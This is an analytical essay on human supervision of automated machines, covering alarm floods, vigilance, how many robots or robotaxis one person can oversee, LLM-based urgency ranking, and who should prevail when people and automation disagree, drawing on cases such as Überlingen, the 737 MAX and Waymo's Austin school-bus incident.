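On July 24, 1994, a thunderstorm disturbed the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and the alarms came too fast. An outlet valve on a distillation column was shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept entering the column but could not leave. The liquid eventually overfilled a drum in the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded about five hours after the trouble began. Twenty-six people had minor injuries. Britain's Health and Safety Executive published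 its report on the accident in 1997.

In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, about one every 2.4 seconds. The control system gave 87% of its alarms high priority, so the ranking could hardly help them choose. The operators had five hours before the fault took effect, far longer than they would have on a road, but they spent that time dealing with symptoms. They had no display comparing the flow into the column with the flow out of it, which might have led them to the valve.

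### How many alarms a person can handle

Five years after the explosion, EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users, published guidance on alarm systems that many process plants now follow. It sets benchmarks for the average alarm rate one operator should face in steady operation. The right-hand column below adds a simple calculation, assuming each alarm takes two minutes to understand and deal with.

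| Average rate | EEMUA's judgement | Share of the operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one in 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable | Under 20% |
| One in 5 minutes | Manageable | 40% |
| One in 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding | 100% |
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable | Over 200% |

The reasoning is that an alarm is a request for action. If alarms arrive faster than a person can respond, the person has to skip some and will probably start acknowledging them without reading them. The operator also needs time between alarms to check the whole plant. Under the guidance, up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major disturbance count as manageable. The Milford Haven operators received alarms at about 25 times that rate.

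These benchmarks are rules of thumb based on the number of alarms, regardless of how hard each one is to handle. Ten alarms with one obvious cause may be easier than two that contradict each other. A plant could also reach a low rate by switching off alarms that people need, so a low rate doesn't prove that the system is good.

Alarm rationalisation is the usual way to reduce the alarm rate. Engineers ask of each alarm what the operator should do about it, how long the operator has to act, and what happens if the operator does nothing. An alarm that requires no action becomes a log entry. Engineers can also suppress alarms that follow from another alarm and reserve high priority for a small share of alarms, about 5% in EEMUA's guidance.

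This would have helped at Milford Haven. In Washington it could have made things worse if managers had simply removed the alarms that staff ignored, because some of those alarms were signs that the system could not detect trains.

Bahodi and colleagues had novices monitor three or six simulated robots, one of which went off its path every five seconds. The novices tended to fixate on explicit warnings. Warnings are meant to draw attention, but even good ones may leave less of it for a robot whose fault has set off no alarm.

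### Calling people only when the machine needs them

Another approach is to stop watching continuously and let the software summon someone. NASA's Johnson Space Center tried this in the 1990s with software that managed oxygen and carbon dioxide for four people living in a sealed habitat for 91 days. Earlier tests had needed staff at the console for two eight-hour shifts a day, or 112 hours a week. Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues report in *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* that the new software typically needed six to eight hours of staff time a week, plus six for each burning of waste and three for each planting and harvest.

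In a later water-recycling test, the software ran 98.75% of the time over 12 months. One engineer at a time was on call and checked it three or four times a day, often from an office. People still had to step in when computers failed, the network had trouble or clumps of microbes blocked the water processor.

The main objection comes from Bainbridge's argument. Someone who has not been watching a machine does not know its state when called in, and if learning it takes 15 minutes, the call must come more than 15 minutes before the harm. Schreckenghost and colleagues recognised that engineers might lose awareness and skill, and found it essential for the software to store a summary of trends, recent actions and their effects, and faults it had already dealt with. This seems a sensible answer for air and water systems, where faults often develop slowly. But the tests measured reliability and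 labour saved, and did not compare how well people handled a fault without having watched the system with how well they did after a shift of watching.

The approach also depends on the software detecting that it needs help. In Tempe, the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a request to be of any use. Operators who are asked for help can also give the wrong answer, as the school bus error in Austin showed.

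### Keeping the watchers alert

Employers can plant test events in jobs that require someone to watch continuously. Airport security does this by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect this to work, since people watched more closely when the automation's performance varied.

Bainbridge objects to artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because operators will stop trusting the computer. They may then make every decision themselves and check the machine as well, which adds to their work. Planting a test event only in the display avoids some of this, because the machine keeps performing normally. But a supervisor who sees a test every hour and a real emergency once a year would see well over a thousand tests for each emergency, and might treat the emergency as another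 test. Tests also cover only the faults someone thought to include.

Shorter shifts deal with vigilance decline directly. When Mackworth alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, detection stayed close to its starting level. This is expensive, because continuous cover then needs at least twice as many people. Short shifts also leave operators less time to work with a full understanding of the situation. If an operator coming on shift takes 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process, that uses up at least half of a half-hour turn.

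After Tempe, Uber limited operators to four hours a shift in the driver's seat. That may reduce fatigue, but four hours is eight times as long as Mackworth's turns, and the operator in the crash had spent only about 45 minutes of her shift driving. Uber's other changes were better suited to the accident. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. Such a camera would very likely have caught somebody watching television. It is less useful when the operator's mind wanders, because a person can look at the road without taking it in. Bainbridge similarly noticed that operators who had to keep a written log could copy down numbers without noticing what they were.

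None of these measures restores lost skill. Bainbridge suggests restoring it by letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if manual control is impractical. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach people how to work out unfamiliar problems as well as how to handle familiar ones.

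## How many machines one person can supervise

Even an alert, well-trained supervisor can deal with only one machine at a time, so the more machines they supervise, the longer a machine in trouble may wait. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise without performance falling below a set level. The usual method for estimating it comes from research on search robots, where a stuck robot mainly causes delay.

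### The fan-out formula

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines and measures the two averages the estimate needs. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable threshold. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring it back to full performance.

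Suppose a robot can run alone for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help. While it runs alone, the person has time to help ten other robots for a minute each. Adding the first robot makes 11:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 10 ÷ 1 + 1 = 11

A year earlier, Olsen and Wood had proposed a slightly different version in *Fan-out*. They divided activity time, which is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command, by interaction time. If the robot keeps working while the person helps it, its activity time is 11 minutes and the two versions agree. If it stands still during the help, its activity time is ten minutes and the answer is ten, although the person still looks after 11 robots, one of which is always standing still.

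In a mixed fleet, each robot must be able to run alone for as long as the person needs to help all the others. If one of the 11 robots could run alone for only five minutes, it would drop below the threshold while the person was still helping the other ten.

The number of machines one person can supervise also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. If a person has to stop a car from hitting a pedestrian who steps out in front of it, the car's neglect time is practically zero and the fan-out is one. A person can supervise several cars only if the software avoids collisions without their help.

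### Why the formula gives an upper limit

Eleven one-minute visits fill an 11-minute cycle. This schedule works only if the person never rests, never needs time to work out what a robot is doing, and never finds two robots in trouble at once. If one visit takes three minutes, every robot after it gets help two minutes late, and the person has no spare time to catch up.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, correct for this by adding the time a vehicle spends waiting:

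fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or has not yet noticed the problem or caught up on the situation. If each kind of delay averages 30 seconds, the operator in the example can supervise 10 ÷ (1 + 1) + 1 = 6 robots instead of 11. Cummings and Mitchell found that the second kind of delay alone cut estimated capacity by 36%, even in a highly automated system that the operator managed by exception. A cut of that size would reduce 11 robots to seven.

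Neglect time is also easy to overestimate. Olsen and Wood first measured it by leaving simulated robots alone in a maze until they got stuck. People operating the robots left them alone for much less time, because they saw trouble coming and stepped in early, or didn't trust the robots with distant goals.

Groups of eight people then raced for prize money, each person controlling 18 simulated robots, and the experiments measured how many robots were active on average. With the simplest robots, which stopped at any obstacle, the average was 1.46. With robots that planned a route around nearby obstacles, it was 5.11, and in a maze with fewer obstacles it rose to 9.09. A smaller screen that forced people to scroll reduced the 5.11 average to 3.97. When the simplest robots moved three times as fast, the average fell from 2.54 to 0.89, so people could not keep even one robot moving all the time.

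Fan-out therefore depends on the environment as well as on the person and the machine. A fleet that moves from quiet suburbs to a crowded city centre may need more supervisors for the same cars. Olsen and Wood, whose robots never crashed, acknowledge that real accidents would reduce people's trust, and expect this to shorten activity times.

The maximum number of machines a person can keep up with may be a poor target. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, had 48 people search for simulated bombs and mines with robots, either alone or in pairs. People in pairs each controlled over a third fewer robots than people working alone. In the harder version of the task, they also answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and reported less mental effort. In a separate computer simulation, total performance peaked when the operator left half their capacity unused, because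 they could help robots before performance dropped to the minimum acceptable level.

The 50% figure depends on the simulation's settings, as Whetten and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment only weakly supports the claim that lighter workloads don't reduce performance, because people in pairs found fewer bombs each (3.56 against 5) and the groups were too small to tell whether that was chance. The argument for spare capacity is stronger for dangerous machines than for search robots, though, since a fully occupied supervisor has no time for an emergency.

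### A pool of agents

Waymo's agents answer requests as they come in, as in a call centre, rather than checking on each car in turn. With about 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents on duty, there are about 43 vehicles for each agent.

Whether 70 agents are enough depends on how often the cars request help and how long each answer takes. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. Waymo describes the average answer as taking a "matter of seconds", which is too vague to use in a calculation. This example therefore assumes that each of the 3,000 cars requests help once an hour and that each answer takes an agent one minute on average.

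3,000 requests an hour × 1/60 of an hour each = 50 agents busy on average

That leaves 20 of the 70 agents free on average. A standard call-centre formula, Erlang C, gives the share of requests that arrive when every agent is busy. It assumes that requests arrive independently, that answers vary randomly in length, and that any agent can take any request. The table shows what happens if the average answer takes longer.

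| Average answer | Agents busy on average | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 50 | 0.5% | 3 seconds |
| 75 seconds | 62.5 | 26% | 10 seconds |
| 80 seconds | 66.7 | 59% | 24 seconds |
| 90 seconds | All 70 | Eventually all | Keeps growing |

If the average answer takes 15 seconds longer, the share of requests that have to wait rises from one in 200 to one in four. Handling the requests in the last row would take 75 agents, so the backlog grows as long as requests keep arriving at that rate.

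Averages can hide dangerous delays even in the first row. The average wait for an agent is about a hundredth of a second across all requests, but about 12 requests a day wait more than ten seconds. Answer times vary more, and under the same assumptions one answer in 20 takes longer than three minutes, or 3,600 a day. A slow answer is an inconvenience if the car is parked at the kerb, but could be fatal if it has stopped on a railway crossing. If waiting is dangerous, the company needs to know what share of answers arrive after the time to effect, which it cannot work out from the average.

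The assumed rate of one request per car per hour may well be wrong. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour, so 3,000 requests an hour would mean five requests for every four rides, which may be too many. But if an answer took only ten seconds, each car could send six requests an hour and still keep 50 agents busy on average, so the number of agents on duty is compatible with either rate. Waymo's 70 agents also include the team that deals with collisions and emergency services, so fewer than 70 are free for routine questions. On the other hand, the 3,000 cars are probably not all on the road at once.

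The senator's office treats frequent requests for help as a sign that the cars are less autonomous than the companies claim. But cars designed to be cautious could also send requests in situations they could handle alone, so a high rate would not show that the service is unsafe. The companies should still disclose the rate and the range of answer times, because outsiders need both to check whether there are enough agents.

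The calculation also fails when requests have a common cause, such as the San Francisco power cut that led many Waymo cars to request help at once.

Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, try to keep vehicles from needing the operator at the same time. In their example, three vehicles drive themselves through a city but need an operator to drive them remotely through each roundabout. If the vehicles control their own speed, a planner can space them so that no two are in roundabouts at the same time. In heavy traffic, the gaps can close, and the operator then has to send the vehicles through the city one at a time, which saves no labour. If the vehicles can pull over, each can wait outside the roundabout until the operator is free.

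Pulling over is the most practical of these options because the vehicle can wait somewhere safe, but it works only if the vehicle recognises the trouble before it is too late to pull over. Nickerson and Skiena also cite a study of remote driving in which the average intervention lasted 161 seconds. With ten minutes of neglect time, interventions of that length would reduce the fan-out from 11 to below five, even if no vehicle had to wait for the operator.

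### Why the published numbers disagree

Experiments and real operations give very different numbers of machines per person, largely because they give the person different work.

| Setting | Machines per person | What the person did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military field exercise (DARPA) | Over 100 | Chose tactics for groups of robots | Estimated workload, completed missions |
| Waymo's service, February 2026 | About 43 | Answered questions from cars | Staffing figures only |
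| Drone inspection simulator | 5, 10 or 15 | Monitored and rerouted drones, and sometimes flew one | Awareness, output and workload |
| Control-room simulator (Coventry University) | 3 to 9 | Watched cars and decided whether a standby driver should step in | Speed and accuracy of responses |
| Display mock-ups (NASA) | Up to 10 | Assessed displays for monitoring aircraft | Operators' opinions |
| Ship simulator | 1 or 3 | Monitored ships and intervened | Performance when intervening |

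The largest number, 100, comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its aerial drones and ground rovers gathered information at urban training sites. A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset chose a tactic, called a "play", for a group of robots, which then worked out their own movements. In the final exercise, researchers used body sensors to estimate the commander's workload. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the estimate frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time. In one part of a mission, the longest overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, and 95% of the estimates were in the normal range.

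The commander completed the missions, so one person can direct 100 robots as a group, but completing a mission does not require noticing every robot about to hurt somebody. A swarm can still gather the information after losing a few robots, but a robotaxi company's successful trips do not make up for a fatal collision. A car at 50 km/h would travel three kilometres during the commander's longest overload.

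Coventry University's experiment was closer to road supervision. Experienced drivers who had done little monitoring watched three to nine simulated cars in a mock control room. They decided whether a standby driver should take over, but could not drive the cars themselves. According to Highways News' *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, their performance was best with about five cars, stayed steady up to seven, and was considerably worse with nine. With three cars, some people intervened too often, perhaps because they had too little to do.

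The article concludes that one person can "safely monitor" up to five vehicles. That claim is too strong, because people took 13 seconds on average to respond, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 180 metres in that time. Five may be a sensible workload for deciding when to send a driver to a car that is stuck or behaving oddly, but a person who responds that slowly cannot keep five cars from hitting pedestrians.

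The evidence on aircraft from NASA's Langley Research Center is less direct. Its researchers flew five drones at once, with each supervisor monitoring only one, then ran simulations in which supervisors monitored several. They also showed operators static mock-ups of a display for ten aircraft. The operators worried about the amount of information, and the researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new interface. Opinions about still images can't establish an exact limit, although a consultant in Aerospace America interpreted the finding as a sign that more than four aircraft would be problematic. Michael Politowicz, one of the NASA researchers, doubts that there is a single answer, because the number depends on what the operator is asked to do.

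Veitch and colleagues found that people did worse supervising three slow ships than one, which looks odd beside these figures. The difference may be that the participants had to intervene within a minute or less, whereas a Waymo agent never has to steer a car out of danger. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration of one operator reliably supervising several vessels in realistic conditions. Most control centres for such ships still assign one operator to each vessel.

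In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) varied the number of machines while keeping the task largely the same. Six experienced pilots used a three-dimensional map in a headset to supervise fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 for awareness of the mission's progress and of the drones' condition, including faults.

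| Fleet size | Awareness of drone condition | Awareness of mission progress | Inspection points covered per drone | Total covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 32.1 | 482 |

The last column multiplies the average per drone by the number of drones. Fifteen drones covered more than twice as many points as five, so 15 would be the best choice for output alone. But the pilots' awareness of the drones' condition fell by about a quarter when the fleet grew to ten, so five would be better if faults mattered most. With larger fleets, pilots also relied more on the autopilot and mostly reacted to alerts. One pilot said he would be comfortable with five, that ten would be "pushing it", and that he would supervise 15 only in a simulator.

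Six pilots are too few to establish a limit, and their scores varied widely. GPS faults also became more common as the fleet grew, so the pilots had more to keep track of for each question. Still, Xu and colleagues' conclusion that pilots can maintain awareness with five to ten drones seems too optimistic, because most of the drop in safety awareness came as the fleet grew from five drones to ten.

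Waymo can have 43 cars per agent because its agents don't watch the cars continuously. If they had to, with five cars per person as in Coventry's experiment, Waymo would need 600 people on duty for its 3,000 cars instead of 70. A law that caps the number of vehicles per person therefore means little unless it also specifies what the person must do.

### Software that chooses where people look

A company can have software rank the whole fleet by urgency, instead of having supervisors watch every vehicle or wait for one to ask for help. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a language model. Each car sends a short message with the nearby road layout, the objects it has detected and its planned path. The model generates a written explanation of the situation and an urgency score, where 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10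 means immediate danger. A supervisor can then deal with the highest scores first, and the explanation should help them understand the scene faster.

The message is about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for camera images, so a company could follow many cars without streaming all their video. On 1,982 test cases, the score was wrong 12.12% of the time, compared with 13.63% for the best general-purpose model tested, though the comparison was not fully controlled. Peng and colleagues count a score as wrong if it is below the human-checked label or more than two points above it. The error rate therefore combines missed danger with false alarms, and there is no separate figure for how often the system rated an immediate danger as harmless.

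The model also took an average of 4.4 seconds to respond, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 61 metres. The system is therefore better suited to finding cars heading for trouble than to preventing an imminent collision. The test used recorded driving scenes and artificially altered plans, with no human operators, so it did not measure whether the ranking helps people make better decisions.

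A more fundamental objection is that the supervisor never sees what the ranking misses. With FleetAgent, some of those misses would start in the car, because the model receives only what the car reports. If the car's software fails to detect a pedestrian, the message contains no pedestrian and a dangerous plan can look safe. The ranking can catch a bad plan when the car has detected its surroundings correctly, but it has no independent way to correct detection errors. Camera images would help but would require much more data.

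Ranking may still be much better than choosing cars at random. A supervisor who looks at one of 43 cars at random has about a 2% chance of picking the one in trouble. If the software put that car at the top of the list nine times out of ten, the supervisor would have a far better chance of helping it. The objection is a reason not to count the supervisor as a second check on the cases the ranking leaves out. It matters most if a company uses the ranking to justify fewer staff and then assumes they are overseeing the whole fleet.

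False alarms also limit the benefit. Suppose the software scores 3,000 cars once a minute and wrongly marks 1% of them as urgent. That gives agents 30 extra cases a minute. If each case takes a minute, the extra cases occupy 30 agents. Together with the 50 already busy in the earlier example, that makes 80, more than the 70 on duty. Raising the threshold for an alert would reduce the load, but the software would miss more real emergencies.

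A company can estimate what the ranking misses by having people review a random sample of low-ranked moments, but the sample must be large because dangerous moments are rare. If reviewers checked 1,000 low-ranked moments and found no danger, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000. In a fleet of 3,000 cars scored once a minute, that could mean nine missed moments every minute. Reviewing every hard brake, collision and passenger complaint would find some misses with less work, but only after those events had happened.

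## Who prevails when human and machine disagree

A supervisor who looks at the right machine in time may still disagree with what its software is about to do. An override is a human command that takes precedence over the automation. Designers have to decide in advance which commands can override the automation, because there is no time to decide during a fault.

### Five powers over a machine

People can have at least five kinds of power over a machine that controls itself. The last column gives a reasonable default for each, though designers sometimes choose differently.

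| Power | What the person does | What the machine may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Orders the machine to end what it is doing | Only the manner, such as how hard to brake |
| Veto | Forbids one action the machine has proposed or begun | Nothing, but it may choose a different action |
| Take over | Controls the motion or process directly | The handover, if the change of control would itself be dangerous |
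| Advise | Supplies a fact or suggests a path | Any advice that conflicts with its sensors or safety limits |
| Disable a safeguard | Switches off an automatic protection | Most requests, unless a second person agrees or the machine is already safe without it |

The red button at Rio Tinto's mine lets people stop the machines. Similarly, NASA's standard for spacecraft that carry people (NASA, 2023) requires that the crew at least be able to order an approaching uncrewed spacecraft to hold, continue or break away.

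Tesla's remote operators can take over a nearly stationary car, but only if its software allows it. According to the company's letter to Senator Markey, the system checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts any commands. These checks are a sensible protection against a bad connection, but a fault in the software that grants access could lock the operator out when the operator is most needed.

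The other six companies describe remote staff who mainly advise. May Mobility says in its letter that its agents are "incapable of overriding the vehicle". NASA's standard for manual control of a spacecraft is much stricter. The crew must be able to bypass the automated guidance, and choosing among options the guidance offers does not count as manual control. By that test, a remote agent who approves one of a car's proposed paths has no control over the car, even if the approval sets it moving.

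### The argument for a human last word

The case for always letting a person override has four premises:

1. Automation will sometimes meet a situation that its designers missed.
2. A person can recognise that situation in time.
3. The person can then choose and carry out a better action than the machine would.
4. Overriding prevents more harm than it causes when people override a machine that was right.

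The first premise has strong support. NASA accepts that proving complex software free of hazardous behaviour is very difficult, however well engineers develop and test it, and therefore requires a way to limit the damage.

Suppose a machine picks the right one of two actions 99.9% of the time, a person picks it 99% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 100,000 decisions they disagree about 1,100 times, and the person is wrong in about 1,000 of those. Always letting the person overrule the machine would raise the number of mistakes from about 100 to about 1,000.

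Now suppose the designers did not foresee the situation, so the machine is right only half the time, while the person is right 90% of the time. When they disagree, the person is right nine times out of ten. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a power to override helps if people use it mostly in situations the designers did not foresee. People therefore need some way to tell those situations from ordinary ones.

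### Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying towards each other's paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units coordinate by radio, and one instructs its crew to climb while the other instructs its crew to descend. The pilots do the flying. The 2004 report by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, gives the timing:

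| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

A co-pilot on the Tupolev pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The 757's crew followed their own TCAS advisory and descended too. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board the two planes.

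The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the 757's crew followed TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. They could have avoided the collision if both had followed the same one. If both had obeyed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. If the 757 had stayed at 36,000 feet, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

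Humans made the final decisions throughout, since TCAS could only advise. That counts against the second and third premises, but the controller was also badly placed to judge. He could not see the TCAS instructions on his screen, and he was working alone at two workstations with another aircraft on approach. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict warning and the main telephone line. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger but could not reach him by phone.

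The crew had seen both instructions, but their rules did not make clear which to follow. The BFU criticised the international and company rules as incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev operator's manual treated the controller's instructions as more important and TCAS as an additional aid. There had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction instead of TCAS.

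In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made clear that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This rule is better than a general preference for humans or machines. The two TCAS units coordinate and react within seconds, so their instructions should override those of a controller who knows less, while the pilot can still refuse to descend into a mountain. A later version of TCAS is also better at reversing its instructions when one crew doesn't comply, which the version at Überlingen handled badly.

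### The 737 MAX

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots had to counter software that was responding to a false sensor reading. The software, called MCAS, turned the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

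On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Indonesia's accident investigators found that a miscalibrated sensor had read about 21 degrees too high. The flight-control software, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times with the switch on his control column. Each press stopped MCAS, but it could start again five seconds after he released the switch.

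Pulling the column back didn't stop MCAS either, although on earlier 737s that movement cut off automatic nose-down adjustment of the tail. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS, so the crew had no reason to expect the difference.

Two other switches could disable the electric motor that moved the tail. The day before, another crew flying the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor had used them after a few minutes and landed safely. That flight is good evidence that people can sometimes save a machine in a situation its designers missed. The next crew did not find this solution, and the captain handed over control shortly before the final dive.

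On March 10, 2019, the automated system MCAS began pushing down the nose of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew soon used the switches that cut power to the electric motor adjusting the tail. They then had to adjust it by hand with a wheel, but the force of the air at their high speed made this too hard. They apparently switched the motor back on, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died. Commenting on Ethiopia's 2022 report, the NTSB agreed that MCAS had played a central part but objected that the report paid too little attention to the crew's actions. The engines had stayed at take-off thrust, which contributed to the high speed.

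Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the tail within a few seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail, without reproducing the sensor failure behind it. In the real flights, that failure also caused alerts about disagreeing speeds and altitudes, and a stall warning that shook the control column. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session, and had judged the result catastrophic.

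The pilots therefore had an override, but it could help only if they found it and were physically able to use it. This is a problem for the third premise, because recognising the fault did not save flight 302. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once for each event and never push harder than a pilot could counter with the column, so that a pilot could resist it without first diagnosing the fault.

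### NASA's two rules

NASA requires that a crew be able to manually override high-level automation, including automatic aborts and mode changes. The crew does not need to control every part. For example, nobody could adjust each valve that feeds propellant to an engine, but a throttle that moves several valves together gives the crew the same function. NASA's *Human Rated Software Requirements* lists the override among 14 human-rating requirements that concern software, so a project has to design it in from the start.

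The exception applies only when the change to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. It does not let the software refuse a handover because it rates the crew's plan below its own. Engineers and NASA's technical authorities decide during design how to apply the rule and document their decision, so the software does not create an exception in flight.

This is a good principle for fast machines on Earth. A remote person who has not been watching a car should not suddenly receive the steering at 50 km/h. Some fighter aircraft go further and briefly take control from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. But an exception for the handover doesn't protect the crew if the automation fails in that phase, so another safeguard has to cover that failure. NASA requires the spacecraft to detect an impending catastrophic rocket failure during launch and start an abort automatically.

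Bayt requires a spacecraft ascending from the Moon to be able to finish the manoeuvre without help from the crew or Earth, because the forces could briefly incapacitate the crew. The crew may still override the spacecraft, so a machine can be capable of operating without people and remain under their authority.

NASA's companion rule requires a spacecraft to withstand at least one inadvertent operator action without a catastrophe, even if one system has already failed. An "operator" includes anyone who sends commands from a control centre. Bayt also ranks the ways to manage human error. The first choice is to prevent it, the second is to make it less likely and easier to correct, and the last is to limit its effects.

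The two rules conflict because a control that is easy to reach in an emergency is also easy to use by mistake. Designers often require two steps, such as unlocking a control before moving it, but this works only if the first step is harmless. On October 31, 2014, the co-pilot of SpaceShipTwo, an experimental rocket plane, unlocked its movable tail at about Mach 0.8 instead of waiting for Mach 1.4. Moving the tail was supposed to require a second action, but the force of the air moved it anyway, and the craft broke apart, killing the co-pilot. The NTSB faulted the builder, Scaled Composites, for failing to consider that a single human error could be catastrophic.

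A rule meant to prevent inadvertent actions protects less against deliberate but mistaken ones. The Tupolev's crew meant to descend, so requiring them to use two more switches would not have changed their decision.

### A wrong answer in Austin

A remote agent used the power to advise in Austin in January 2026, wrongly answering "No" to a Waymo's question about a stopped school bus's signals. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the bus had stopped on an undivided road in clear daylight, and the Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it before the Waymo sent its question, and a fourth passed before the agent answered. The Waymo then drove on, and the car behind it followed.

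Shepardson (2026) wrote in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. Whether the cars prompted it matters because software that treats other drivers' behaviour as evidence that it may go could become less cautious when those drivers break the law.

The car's first action was correct, and the human answer led it to do something worse. But five human drivers passed the same bus, so people in general were not a reliable safeguard that morning. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who believes the cars perform better around school buses than human drivers. He also praised the school district's reported success in reducing violations by human drivers, which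 had exceeded 10,000 a year. CBS News counted at least two dozen violations by Waymo's cars in Austin. These totals don't show whether Peña is right, because they leave out how many buses each group met.

They also do not show how often an agent was to blame. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the January incident, and the software itself had trouble with school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under federal review came after the software fix.

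The companies' assurances to Senator Markey address unsafe path suggestions better than wrong information about the scene. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Motional wrote that its car will not proceed if it detects an object in the planned path, whatever the agent suggests. Zoox wrote that its vehicle would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". In each case the car compares a path with what its sensors detect. The Austin agent instead supplied information about the bus's signals. A car that checks only whether its path is clear could find the road empty and still pass the bus illegally.

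The car could still have weighed the answer against its own evidence. Suppose its software put the chance that the signals were active at 90%, and agents answer this question correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the odds that the signals are active fall from 9 to 1 to

9 × (0.01 ÷ 0.99) = 1/11

or a chance of one in 12. That is far too high for driving past a bus that is loading children when the alternative is a short wait. A second "No" from an agent whose errors are unrelated would reduce the chance to about one in 1,100, but if both agents saw the same poor picture, the second answer would add much less.

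These numbers are illustrative because Waymo has not published the car's confidence or its agents' error rate. Waymo says in its letter that cars may ask for context even when they can confidently proceed, so the question alone does not show that the car was unsure. The senator had also asked each company to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo replied five weeks after the Austin incident and withheld these details as confidential. Motional said it had had no such incidents. Without records of the advice that cars accepted and rejected, outsiders cannot tell how well the power to refuse works.

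### More cautious, but never less

One compromise is to let people make a machine more cautious at any time, but never less. Anyone could order a stop or a lower speed but could not override a limit set by the machine's software. A mistaken command would then usually cause only a delay. In Austin, the agent's "No" could not have released the car, which would have waited until its own software detected that the signals had ended.

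A strict rule that no human may release a stopped car would defeat much of the purpose of remote assistance, which is to get stuck cars moving. Motional wrote that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 helped cars deal with unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6%, but a car that meets such an obstacle may still need somebody to tell it that it can go round. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that, after the collision in Santa Monica, the Waymo stopped in a traffic lane and a remote agent later directed it to the kerb. The rule would have left the car in the lane until somebody arrived.

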